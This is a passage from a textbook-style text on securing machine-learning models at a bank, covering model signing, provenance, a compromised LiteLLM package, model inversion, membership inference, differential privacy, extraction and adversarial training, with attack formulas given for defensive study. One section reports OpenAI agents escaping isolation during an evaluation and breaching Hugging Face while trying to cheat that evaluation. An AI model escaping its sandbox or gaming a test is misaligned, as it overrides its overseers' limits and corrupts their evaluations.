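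The publisher's signature covers only the files the publisher signed. If the bank converts a pickle file to safetensors or fine-tunes the model, the hashes change. The bank then has to sign the new version itself and record the hash of the original. It should verify its own signature each time the assistant starts, because somebody could alter the file after it enters the registry.

Some large companies have begun to sign models. NVIDIA signs each model version in the OpenSSF format, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, says NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle hub are adopting it. There seems to be no published figure for the share of models that are signed. If the bank's chosen model is unsigned, the bank can at least record the files' hashes when it first downloads them, as it would pin a software library. The hashes will reveal later changes, but not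 tampering before the download.

### Provenance and bills of materials

A signature identifies the publisher of a finished file but does not show how the file was made. Build provenance records this, usually under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that OpenSSF maintains for ordinary software. An SLSA provenance record lists the hash of the finished file, the system that built the file, the build settings and, ideally, the hash of every input.

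SLSA has three levels for builds. Level 1 requires only that a provenance record exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record, which makes it harder for a developer to fake. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key, so that a malicious build script cannot forge its own record.

For a trained model, the inputs would include the training code, the dataset, the hyperparameters, and any pretrained model the developers started from. OpenSSF presents SLSA as a tool to extend to machine learning, but it needs some adaptation because training differs from a software build. A build usually finishes in minutes, while training a large model can take weeks, during which engineers may restart it from a saved copy or change the data mixture. A record of only the final run would omit much of what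 shaped the weights.

A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which comes from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began with software libraries and later added fields for models and datasets. A shortened CycloneDX entry for the bank's assistant might look like this, with invented names and the hash cut short:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
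  "name": "customer-assistant",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..."}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "base-model-8b"}
    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{"ref": "support-chats-2026-08"}]
    }
  }
}
```

The `pedigree` field names the downloaded model that the bank fine-tuned. The reference under `datasets` points to a separate entry for the bank's customer chats, with its own hash, owner and description. SPDX records the same link as a "trained on" relationship between a model and a dataset. Like the lineage records for training data, these links let the bank find every model that used a bad dataset. The bank can also use them to find every product built on a downloaded model that turns out to have a backdoor.

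An intruder could edit these records, so they need protection too. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes signing a model's metadata as well as its files. A talk at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, described extending the OpenSSF tool so that one manifest covers the model, its datasets and other related files.

### What the records can prove

Suppose the publisher of the bank's downloaded model unknowingly trained it on 250 poisoned documents, which planted a backdoor. The publisher signs the model, and the bank's software confirms the signature and all the hashes. The bank knows who published the model and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but the backdoor is still there. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says that verification confirms the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators".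 That claim is too strong here, because the creators did not intend the backdoor.

A signature on conventional software doesn't prove that the software is safe either, but the bank may be able to review its source code. The signature is more useful after someone discovers the backdoor, because it identifies who published the file and lets every user check whether they have the same one.

Provenance records for models are also harder to confirm. Retraining rarely gives the same weights, so an outsider usually cannot check a record by repeating the training and comparing hashes. Small models with repeatable training, like those in Levine and Feizi's voting method, are sometimes an exception, but their hashes may still differ on other hardware or with a newer library version.

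The bank could retrain its fraud classifier and compare the two versions' outputs instead. If untampered versions normally differ on 0.5 per cent of test payments, the bank should investigate a version that differs on 5 per cent. But a classifier with a backdoor triggered by one string in the reference field could easily stay within 0.5 per cent, because the test payments probably don't contain that string. The bank therefore has to trust the system that produced the provenance record.

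A bill of materials requires even more trust when it lists training data, because nobody can reliably recover a list of datasets from a model's weights. With ordinary software, a scanner can open the package and often find libraries that the supplier forgot to mention. If a model's supplier leaves out a dataset because its source is embarrassing, the entry will still look complete.

### Stolen credentials

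A model's provenance depends on the platform that trains it, and an intruder may be able to log in to that platform. Platforms such as Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML keep datasets, training jobs and finished models in one place. Hawkins and Thompson studied what an attacker could do on them with valid credentials. In their scenarios, the attacker gains access by tricking a data scientist into approving a login, finding an access key in public source code, or taking an access token from an engineer's computer.

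From then on, the attacker uses the platform's normal functions and doesn't need to find a flaw in it. He can list and download the models that the stolen account can access. This is far easier than training a copy on thousands of the deployed model's answers, and query limits wouldn't prevent it. He can also download the training data or change it, in which case the platform will train on the poisoned version and may issue a signed provenance record that is entirely accurate. A colleague would often review a change to source code before it took effect, but few teams review edits to a dataset in the same way.

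The defences are mostly conventional. Hawkins and Thompson recommend multi-factor authentication, private networks, and accounts that can reach only what their owners need. BigML's access keys never expire, so its customers have to replace them regularly. Vertex AI customers should turn on the logs that show who accessed which data. Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms, and released a tool that lets security staff simulate the attacks and write new ones. The bank might start with an alert for any account that downloads a whole model or training set for the first time. It should also keep the signing key out of the data scientists' reach, so that stealing one of their accounts isn't enough to put a false model in the registry.

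Software packages have the same weakness. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets applications call many language models through one interface, and the bank's assistant could easily depend on it. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the public package index PyPI with malware that collected credentials and sent them to a remote server. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) attributes the upload to an exposed access token. LiteLLM's developers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their build pipeline (*Security Update*, 2026). A scanner often has access to a pipeline's secrets, so adding one gives attackers another target.

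Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says they were online for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC before PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. A company checking whether it installed either version should search the longer period.

Pinned dependencies, a basic conventional control, protected customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs). Requiring a provenance record might also have stopped the malicious versions, if the attacker uploaded them directly with the stolen token, bypassing the normal build. The developers later reported that they and an outside company had checked the previous 20 versions and found no signs of compromise. The attack did not involve model weights, but an application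 that installed the malware could have exposed the credentials for its model registry.

### When the hub is compromised

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the intruders who reached Hugging Face's own systems in July 2026 were OpenAI's models, which had escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation. For anyone who downloads models, the main concern is whether the intruders altered any of the models hosted there.

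Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean. According to the company's later, more detailed timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed connected with the evaluation they were trying to cheat. The company found no effect on any other customer-facing models or datasets.

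The known evidence suggests that the agents read some data but did not alter any hosted models. This evidence comes mainly from the attacked company, which had help from outside forensic specialists. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post, points out that finding no unauthorised change doesn't prove the agents lacked the access to make one.

The agents had got in through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that users upload, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code on the company's servers. The bank should therefore also open downloaded datasets in isolation, even if they appear to contain only text or numbers.

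A bank that downloaded its model before July and recorded the hashes at the time can download the same version again and compare them, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on Hugging Face's investigation. A bank that first downloads the model after the intrusion has no earlier hashes to compare, but it can check the publisher's signature if the publisher signed the model and kept the signing key off the hub.

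## Limiting what a model reveals about its training data

A genuine, correctly signed model can still reveal information about the people whose records trained it. The bank trained its fraud classifier on two million payments, and a merchant who receives the classifier's scores can use them to infer details about some of those payments.

Encryption and access control don't prevent a model from revealing its training data, because neither changes what a permitted answer contains. Suppose a bank lets a merchant query its model for scores. The bank has to send scores the merchant can read, and those scores depend on weights learned from the training records. In conventional software, a query that returns someone else's data is a bug that a developer can fix by correcting the permission. But the merchant's queries are all permitted, and he learns something private only by comparing the answers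 with each other or with facts he already has.

### Working backwards from an answer

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz et al., 2014) introduced model inversion using a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies widely between patients and depends partly on two genes. The attacker can query the model, knows a patient's usual dose and some background such as age, height and race, and wants to find out which variant of a gene the patient has.

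1. He completes the patient's record once for each possible variant.
2. He runs each completed record through the model and notes the predicted dose.
3. He scores each variant by how well its predicted dose fits the real one and how common the variant is.
4. He picks the variant with the highest score.

In symbols, he chooses the value v that maximises

err(y, f(v, x₂, …, x_d)) · p(v),

where f is the model, x₂ to x_d are the facts he knows, y is the real dose, err is the likelihood of a prediction error of that size, and p(v) is the frequency of the variant. Suppose that the model predicts 22, 31 and 40 mg a week for three variants, which 20, 40 and 40 per cent of people have. The patient takes 30 mg, and the model's errors typically have a standard deviation of 8 mg. The attacker's confidence in the second variant rises from 40 per cent to about 57.

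In the experiments, this attack was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than guessing from frequencies alone, and only about 5 points less accurate than a model trained specifically to predict the gene. But it was just 4 points more accurate on patients in the training data than on other patients, and only that difference is clearly a leak from the training records. Most of what the attacker learned was therefore a medical fact, that the gene affects the dose, which he could apply to someone who had never taken part in the study. A useful warfarin model can hardly avoid revealing that fact.

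The gap was much larger in a second study. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes attacks on decision trees, models that sort people by a series of questions. BigML's platform published some trees with the number of training records that had followed each path. The researchers used one of these trees to guess which of 332 survey respondents had admitted to cheating on a partner. With the counts, every "yes" they inferred was correct, although they found only 21 per cent of the people who had said yes. Without the counts, 86 per cent of the inferred "yes" answers were correct. On a larger survey about pornography, the counts raised the share of correct inferences from 39 to 100 per cent, but the attack found only about 1 per cent of the relevant respondents. Both attacks worked far better on people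 in the training data than on others.

Trying every value is impossible for a photograph, which in the same study had 10,304 pixels. The researchers instead attacked a face recognition model by starting with a blank image and repeatedly adjusting all the pixels to raise the model's confidence that the image showed a named person. Each step was

x ← x − λ∇c(x), where c(x) = 1 − f_name(x).

Here f_name(x) is the model's confidence in that name, the gradient ∇c gives the direction in which c rises fastest, and λ sets the step size. Each reconstruction took 1.4 seconds on average for the simplest of three models. Paid volunteers then tried to match each reconstruction to one of five photographs, or say that the person was absent. They were right about 75 per cent of the time for the simplest model, and less often for the two more complex ones.

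### What the attacker recovers

The face attack produced a likeness of a person, not a copy of any photograph in the training set. It exposed individuals because each class in the model represented one person. The fraud classifier has only two classes, so the same attack would produce a typical fraudulent payment, which may not match any real one. The warfarin method is a greater risk to the bank because it can infer a missing fact about a particular customer.

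Recent papers report that face reconstruction succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, but *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that such figures are too high. Researchers usually count a reconstruction as successful if a second model, trained on the same private photographs, also recognises the target. In one experiment, Ho and colleagues gave a second model reconstructions that did not look like the target. It identified 89 per cent of them as the target, compared with 0.9 per cent of ordinary photographs of other people. These reconstructions were a kind of adversarial example, containing patterns that both models associated with the target but that a person would not recognise.

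Testing on another model, as *DiffMI* (2025) recommends, is therefore not enough if both models learned the same task from the same data. Ho and colleagues instead used a general-purpose model that can interpret images to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and found high rates of false success across 27 attack set-ups. The judging model can make mistakes too, but the finding also casts doubt on published defences against inversion, since researchers have mostly measured those with the same flawed test.

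Models can still reveal their training data. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) reconstructed images from models that process both images and text, and human judges matched 53 to 61 per cent of the reconstructions to the right identity. The test used two datasets of celebrity faces and one of dogs. The researchers also reconstructed a few celebrities' faces from LLaVA, a publicly released model that they had not trained.

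Language models can leak records from their training data. In verbatim extraction, an attacker gives the model the beginning of a training document and the model continues it word for word, which may include someone's address. Google tests its Gemma models for this by giving them 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing the model's next 50 tokens with the original. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that every Gemma model trained in the ordinary way reproduced some of its training text, although newer models did so less often.

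### Testing for membership

Membership inference relies on a model's tendency to do better on its training records than on new ones. But a low error on its own proves little, because some records are easy for any model. The strongest attacks therefore compare the model with reference models that the attacker trains himself:

1. The attacker trains many models of the same design on random selections of similar data, so that a given record is in the training set of about half of them.
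2. He measures the error on that record for the models that trained on it and for those that did not.
3. He queries the target model and checks which group its error resembles more.

This takes little compute for a fraud classifier, but so much for a language model that most researchers had used weaker tests, which often did no better than guessing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, to find out whether the tests were weak or language models were hard to attack.

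The researchers measured each attack by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training record higher than a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5. With 128 reference models and one pass through the standard amount of text, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The attack clearly worked, though not very well, and larger models were not consistently more or less exposed. Repeating the training data made the attack considerably more effective. When the researchers halved one model's dataset and trained on it twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

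The records easiest to identify as part of the training data were not the ones the models tended to repeat verbatim. A developer who tests for only one of these leaks therefore learns little about the other.

### A limit on each record's influence

Differential privacy limits what any such attack can learn about a single record. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

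P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With a small ε, training produces nearly the same range of models whether or not a particular record is present. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain the customer's payment and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "yes, it was in the training set". The left-hand side is then his true-positive rate, the chance that he says yes when the payment was there. The probability on the right is his false-positive rate, the chance that he says yes when it wasn't. So

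true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The table shows what this allows an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, if δ is negligible.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | no useful limit |

At ε = 8, the formula gives 298 per cent, so it permits an attack that identifies almost every training record.

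Such a model may still leak very little in practice. The privacy guarantee has to hold against an attacker who knows every other record in the training set and targets the most exposed one. The usual calculation also assumes that he sees every intermediate step of training, whereas a merchant sees only the finished classifier's scores. Hayes and colleagues trained their models without differential privacy, and even a strong attack on those models was only moderately successful. The bank can reasonably hope that ε = 8 gives more protection than the table implies, but it has to measure that extra protection because the formula doesn't guarantee it.

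The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each payment is a record with ε = 1, the guarantee for a customer who made 240 payments in a year can be as weak as ε = 240. The bank should therefore treat all of a customer's payments as one record. Retraining can also weaken the guarantee. Twelve monthly versions, each trained with ε = 1 on data that includes the same customer's, can add up to ε = 12.

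### Training with noise

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes the ordinary training step as follows:

1. The software picks a random batch, in which each record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. It calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each record, meaning the direction and amount by which that record would change the weights. For the simple fraud classifier, this is (p − y)x.
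3. It clips each gradient. If gᵢ is longer than a fixed limit C, the software shrinks it to length C, so that no record can have an unlimited effect.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to each component of the sum, and divides by the batch size.
5. It updates the weights and adds the privacy cost of the step to a running total. Training must stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

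Steps 3 and 4 give the noisy average

g̃ = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise],

where B is the batch size, ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient, and the noise has standard deviation σC in each component. Clipping and noise depend on each other. Without clipping, one bizarre payment could pull the weights so far that no fixed amount of noise would hide it.

Sinha and colleagues at Google used DP-SGD to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They trained it for 100,000 steps with a σ of 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences per batch. The large batch is essential because it keeps the noise small relative to the gradient. Across a billion weights, the noise in each averaged step has a total length of about 4 per cent of C. With 1,000 sequences per batch and the same σ, it would be about 19 times C, while the averaged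 gradient from the real data can be no longer than C. The need for such large batches is a serious obstacle for a bank with less data and fewer processors than Google.

The guarantee is also weaker for text that occupies more than one sequence. Google's data mixture repeats some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. For a sequence with seven identical copies, the standard rule for groups weakens the guarantee from ε = 2 to ε = 14, which is practically no limit. A long document can also span several sequences. Still, VaultGemma showed no memorised text in the extraction test that found some in every other Gemma model.

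The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

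Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably has other causes, because VaultGemma uses the data and much of the design of the older Gemma 2. Private training reduced general knowledge most, as one would expect from a method that stops a model from learning much from any single text.

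A model trained with differential privacy may also state falsehoods in place of facts it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles and had it write about the same topics. For recent articles about AI, 37.7 per cent of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8. The original model, which had never seen the articles, scored 32.9 per cent. The decline at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for these articles, but it was for a set of science articles. Human raters also found more unsupported claims from the private model. The problem did not show up in the private models' perplexity, so a bank that fine-tunes its assistant with differential privacy should check the assistant's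 facts as well as its fluency.

The warfarin study found a far more serious drawback. Fredrikson and colleagues trained differentially private versions of the dosing model and tested them in simulated clinical trials. An ε of 1 or less prevented the attacker from predicting the gene accurately, even though differential privacy does not promise to hide such attributes. But at an ε of 5 or less, the simulated patients had more strokes, bleeding and deaths, with a risk of death up to 1.26 times that under the standard fixed dose, so no setting the researchers tried was both private and safe. Methods newer than these, which date from 2014, might do better, but a hospital in this position would be wiser to restrict access to the model than to add noise to it.

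The main risk of private training, as with tuning against poisoning, is that the fraud classifier will learn too little about rare kinds of fraud. Private training can also conflict with defences against manipulated inputs, so the bank has to test the two together. If the bank fine-tunes a downloaded language model with DP-SGD, the privacy guarantee covers its own customer chats but not the text the original developer trained the model on.

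### Leakage audits before release

A leakage audit is a membership attack that the bank runs on its own model before release. Conventional security tests look for places where the application returns data it should withhold, but an audit has to measure a statistical difference in answers that are all legitimate. The bank could run one as follows:

1. Before training, it sets aside 20,000 payments and tosses a virtual coin for each one. About 10,000 go into the training set and the rest stay out.
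2. It trains the classifier, and also a set of reference models on random selections of payments.
3. It runs the attack on all 20,000 payments and sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly identifies only 10 of the excluded ones, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.
4. It counts how many of the included payments the attack identifies at that threshold. The release gate rejects the model if the number is too high.

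The low false-positive rate matters because average accuracy can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose the attack identifies 100 of the 10,000 included payments and 10 of the excluded ones, and can only guess about the rest. Its overall accuracy is barely above 50 per cent. But when it identifies a payment as a training record, it is right 10 times out of 11, so it still exposes the customers behind those 100 disputed payments.

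An audit can also expose mistakes in private training. If the bank claims ε = 1, the attack should identify at most about 27 of the included payments, apart from sampling error. If it identifies 200, the true-positive rate is 20 times the false-positive rate, which implies an ε of at least ln 20, or about 3. There is probably an error in the clipping, the noise or the accounting. Sharma and colleagues evaluate private training by both its ε and its susceptibility to membership inference, which is sensible because attacking the trained model tests whether it is as private as it was designed to be.

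The coin toss prevents the common error of choosing excluded examples that are newer than the training examples. Several studies of language models used text from after the training cut-off as the excluded examples and reported AUCs of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues explain that those attacks could succeed by distinguishing new text from old. The bank would make the same mistake if it compared training payments from last year with excluded payments from this month, since the attack might only detect inflation.

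A good audit result means little if the attack was weak. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, going from 1 to 8 reference models raised the attack's AUC by 13 per cent, while going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2 per cent. The bank could train 128 extra fraud classifiers, but not 128 extra language models. For its assistant, the bank could audit only the fine-tuning, where the extra training runs are much shorter, and separately test whether the assistant completes real customer chats. Tools can automate part of this work. Dreadnode's *Model Inversion*, a documentation page from a maker of security testing tools, presents the 2015 face attack as a ready-made test.

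### Less data and less detailed answers

Some simpler measures cost less accuracy than differential privacy, although none comes with a guarantee.

Deduplication removes repeated records before training. Hayes and colleagues found that membership was easier to detect when a model trained on each example twice, which suggests that deduplication should help. The evidence is indirect because they also halved the dataset. Removing copies would also close the gap that repeated documents leave in VaultGemma's guarantee. The software has to search for near-duplicates as well as exact ones, or it will miss a copied customer letter whose date has changed. The bank must be more selective with payments, because twelve identical rent payments are twelve real events. Deleting eleven of them would train the classifier to treat rent as unusual.

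Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only what the model needs. An attacker cannot invert a field that the model never used, but may still guess it from related fields. The bank can drop names and exact addresses from the fraud data, and replace a date of birth with an age band. It should also be careful about what it publishes alongside a model, as BigML's record counts showed. Sometimes a sensitive field can stay if the model uses it differently. When Fredrikson and colleagues made the cheating question the first in their decision tree, the tree was at its most accurate, and inversion did only 1 per cent better than the baseline guess. They tested this on one small survey, so it may not apply elsewhere.

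Coarser outputs give an attacker less information about the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the face recognition model's confidence to the nearest 0.05, and the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, because small changes to the image stopped changing the score. They did not test an attacker who adapted to the rounding. The bank could send merchants a risk band, or only "approve" or "decline". Coarser outputs don't protect against someone who has the model file, because they can compute exact scores themselves.

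Adding noise to outputs can reduce accuracy more than rounding them does. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds differentially private noise to the similarity scores a system uses to choose documents that will help a language model answer a question. In one test, the model's accuracy fell from 55 per cent without noise to 39 per cent at ε = 1, below the study's baseline of 46 per cent. At ε = 10, it was still only 40 per cent.

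Query limits work well only against attacks that need many queries. Without the model file, Fredrikson and colleagues' face attack has to estimate the effect of each pixel separately, which takes about 20,600 queries per step. On the simplest model, the attack took about 6 steps, or some 115,000 queries, which would take nearly four months at 1,000 queries a day. On a more complex model, it took about 3,100 steps, which would take 175 years at the same rate. But Dreadnode also offers a version that it says needs far fewer queries. The attacks on survey answers needed only two to four queries per person, and a membership test may need only one, because the attacker does most of the computation on their own reference models. No practical limit would stop these attacks. Like the cap on training records, a query limit should cover groups of linked accounts, and staff should watch the query logs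 for patterns.

### Copying the model

Coarser outputs and query limits also give some protection against model extraction. The simple fraud classifier from the beginning of the subject is very easy to copy if it returns exact scores. Rearranging its formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

so every score p yields one linear equation in the unknown weights. With 20 weights and the constant b, an attacker needs 21 suitably varied payments to calculate the whole model.

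If the classifier answers only "approve" or "decline", an attacker has to search for payments on the boundary between the two. Ten queries narrow a range to about a thousandth of its width, and 20 boundary points determine the rule, so he needs roughly 200 queries, which is ten times as many but still not a lot. A fraudster would find it harder in practice because he has to make real payments and cannot freely choose facts such as the age of an account.

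Neural networks generally have no such shortcut, so the attacker has to train a substitute that is only approximately right, though that may be enough. *Towards Secure MLOps* cites an allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 language model partly with repeated, unauthorised queries to OpenAI's models. Language model developers can hardly prevent this by returning less detailed outputs, since the detailed text is the product. Query limits make copying harder, but paying customers also send many queries.

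Differential privacy doesn't prevent extraction either, because it hides individual training records, while a copyist wants the model's general behaviour. Some developers add a watermark, a hidden pattern of responses that can help show that a suspicious model is a copy. This may help in a lawsuit, but it doesn't prevent copying. An attacker with a close copy can also run inversion searches on it as often as he likes, without the bank's rounding or query limits.

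## Testing and hardening models against manipulated inputs

A fraudster can search for adversarial examples by testing inputs on a copy of a bank's classifier, or by making small payments and seeing which go through. Conventional input validation doesn't stop either method.

Input validation enforces explicit rules, and a tester can confirm that the software always applies them. But a thief can choose payment details that break no rule and receive a low fraud score, such as 480 dollars to a grocer at six in the evening. An honest customer could make the same payment, so no rule can separate the two. The bank therefore has to search for adversarial examples as an attacker would, then train the model to classify them correctly.

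### The attacker's search

Researchers write the attacker's problem as

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ in S.

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, and S the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce by adjusting the weights. The attacker tries to raise the loss by changing only the input.

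The threat model determines S. For images, researchers usually let every pixel change by up to a small amount ε, so that a person would hardly notice. For the fraud classifier, S might let the thief vary the amount, merchant and hour but not the age of the account.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a way to attack in one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

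x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether increasing each input value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

On the simple fraud classifier, the calculation is short. The gradient is (p − y)w, and for a fraudulent payment y is 1, so p − y is negative. The attacker therefore lowers every fact that has a positive weight and raises every fact that has a negative one. The sum z behind the score falls by

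ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose that the classifier uses 20 facts, each measured in standard deviations, that the weights have an average size of 0.5, and that ε is 0.2. Small changes to each fact can then lower z by 2, which takes a payment's score from 0.88 to 0.50. With 2,000 facts and weights of the same size, an ε of 0.002 would have the same effect. This is why images, which contain thousands of values, are easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since they respond almost linearly to small changes. When they changed each pixel of handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits.

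*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast and doesn't find the best attack. The gradient at the original input may point the wrong way a short distance from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects for this by taking many small steps:

1. The attacker starts from a random point within the permitted range around the input.
2. He calculates the gradient there and moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
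3. If a value has left the permitted range, he moves it back to the nearest permitted value.
4. He repeats steps 2 and 3, often 20 to 100 times.

Each round is x ← Π[x + α · sign(∇ₓL)], where Π stands for the correction in step 3.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on several images, from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many different altered images, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. If so, a model that resists PGD should also resist those attacks, though they conceded that PGD could still miss a few isolated inputs with much higher loss.

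### Training on the attacker's best attempts

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training procedure. The engineer looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average of [max L(θ, x + δ, y), over δ in S].

For each batch of training records, the software runs PGD against the current model, replaces the records with the altered versions, keeps the correct labels, and takes an ordinary training step. It has to repeat the attack for every batch because each step updates the model's weights, and changes to the records that caused errors before the update may not cause them afterward.

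How well adversarial training works depends heavily on the attack used to generate the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on examples from a one-step attack, FGSM, and its error on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, measured with the same attack. Mądry and colleagues found that, when larger changes were allowed, networks trained this way learned to recognise only the narrow set of images FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD, a multi-step attack.

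Training on PGD worked better. Mądry and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker could change each by up to 8. The hardened network classified 56.1 per cent of photographs correctly under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under 20 steps. On unaltered photographs it scored 87.3 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the same design after ordinary training.

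The method also needs much more computation. Mądry and colleagues ran 7 attack steps for each training image. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the total is roughly eight times as much, and a three-hour retraining run would take a day. Larger models help, but they need even more computation. Some of the smallest networks the researchers trained against PGD gave the same answer to every image.

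Training for longer can make a model less robust to manipulated inputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then drops significantly as training continues. In its example, accuracy peaked just after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Developers therefore have to attack a held-out set of images during training and keep the version of the model that classifies those images most accurately.

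### Current results and their price

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks hardened image models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table shows the best model in each category next to an ordinary one, with accuracy in per cent. As of May 2026, the newest RobustBench entries were from 2024.

| Images and permitted change | Ordinary model, clean | Ordinary model, attacked | Best hardened model, clean | Best hardened model, attacked |
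|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 94.8 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of up to 0.5 | 94.8 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), each value by up to 8/255 | not listed | not listed | 75.2 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 76.5 | 0.0 | 78.6 | 59.7 |

Hardening clearly works, since the ordinary models get every attacked image wrong. But on the easiest of these datasets, the best model still misclassifies about one photograph in four when an attacker may change each value by up to 8. Progress has also been slow, as the top score in that category on RobustBench was already 65.9 per cent in late 2020.

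The table also makes the loss of clean accuracy from hardening look very small, because the hardened models are much larger than the ordinary ones beside them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 hardened models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Hardening reduced clean accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points in the first CIFAR-10 category, 3.5 in the second, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half the matches were approximate, and the ten exact matches on CIFAR-100 gave a smaller gap of 14.0 points. Only two of the hardened models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point.

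Bunzel's figures sometimes differ from those on Croce and colleagues' leaderboard. He reports 75.3 per cent accuracy under attack for one CIFAR-10 model, which would make it the best, but the leaderboard lists it at 73.1 per cent. Croce and colleagues invite stronger attacks and publish the best estimate they have, so a later test may have lowered the score.

If the fraud classifier lost 7.6 percentage points of accuracy, it would make about 12,700 more mistakes on the bank's 167,000 monthly payments. Nearly all of these would affect honest customers, who make nearly all the payments. Results on photographs may not carry over to payments, so the bank should train an ordinary version alongside the hardened one and compare their accuracy.

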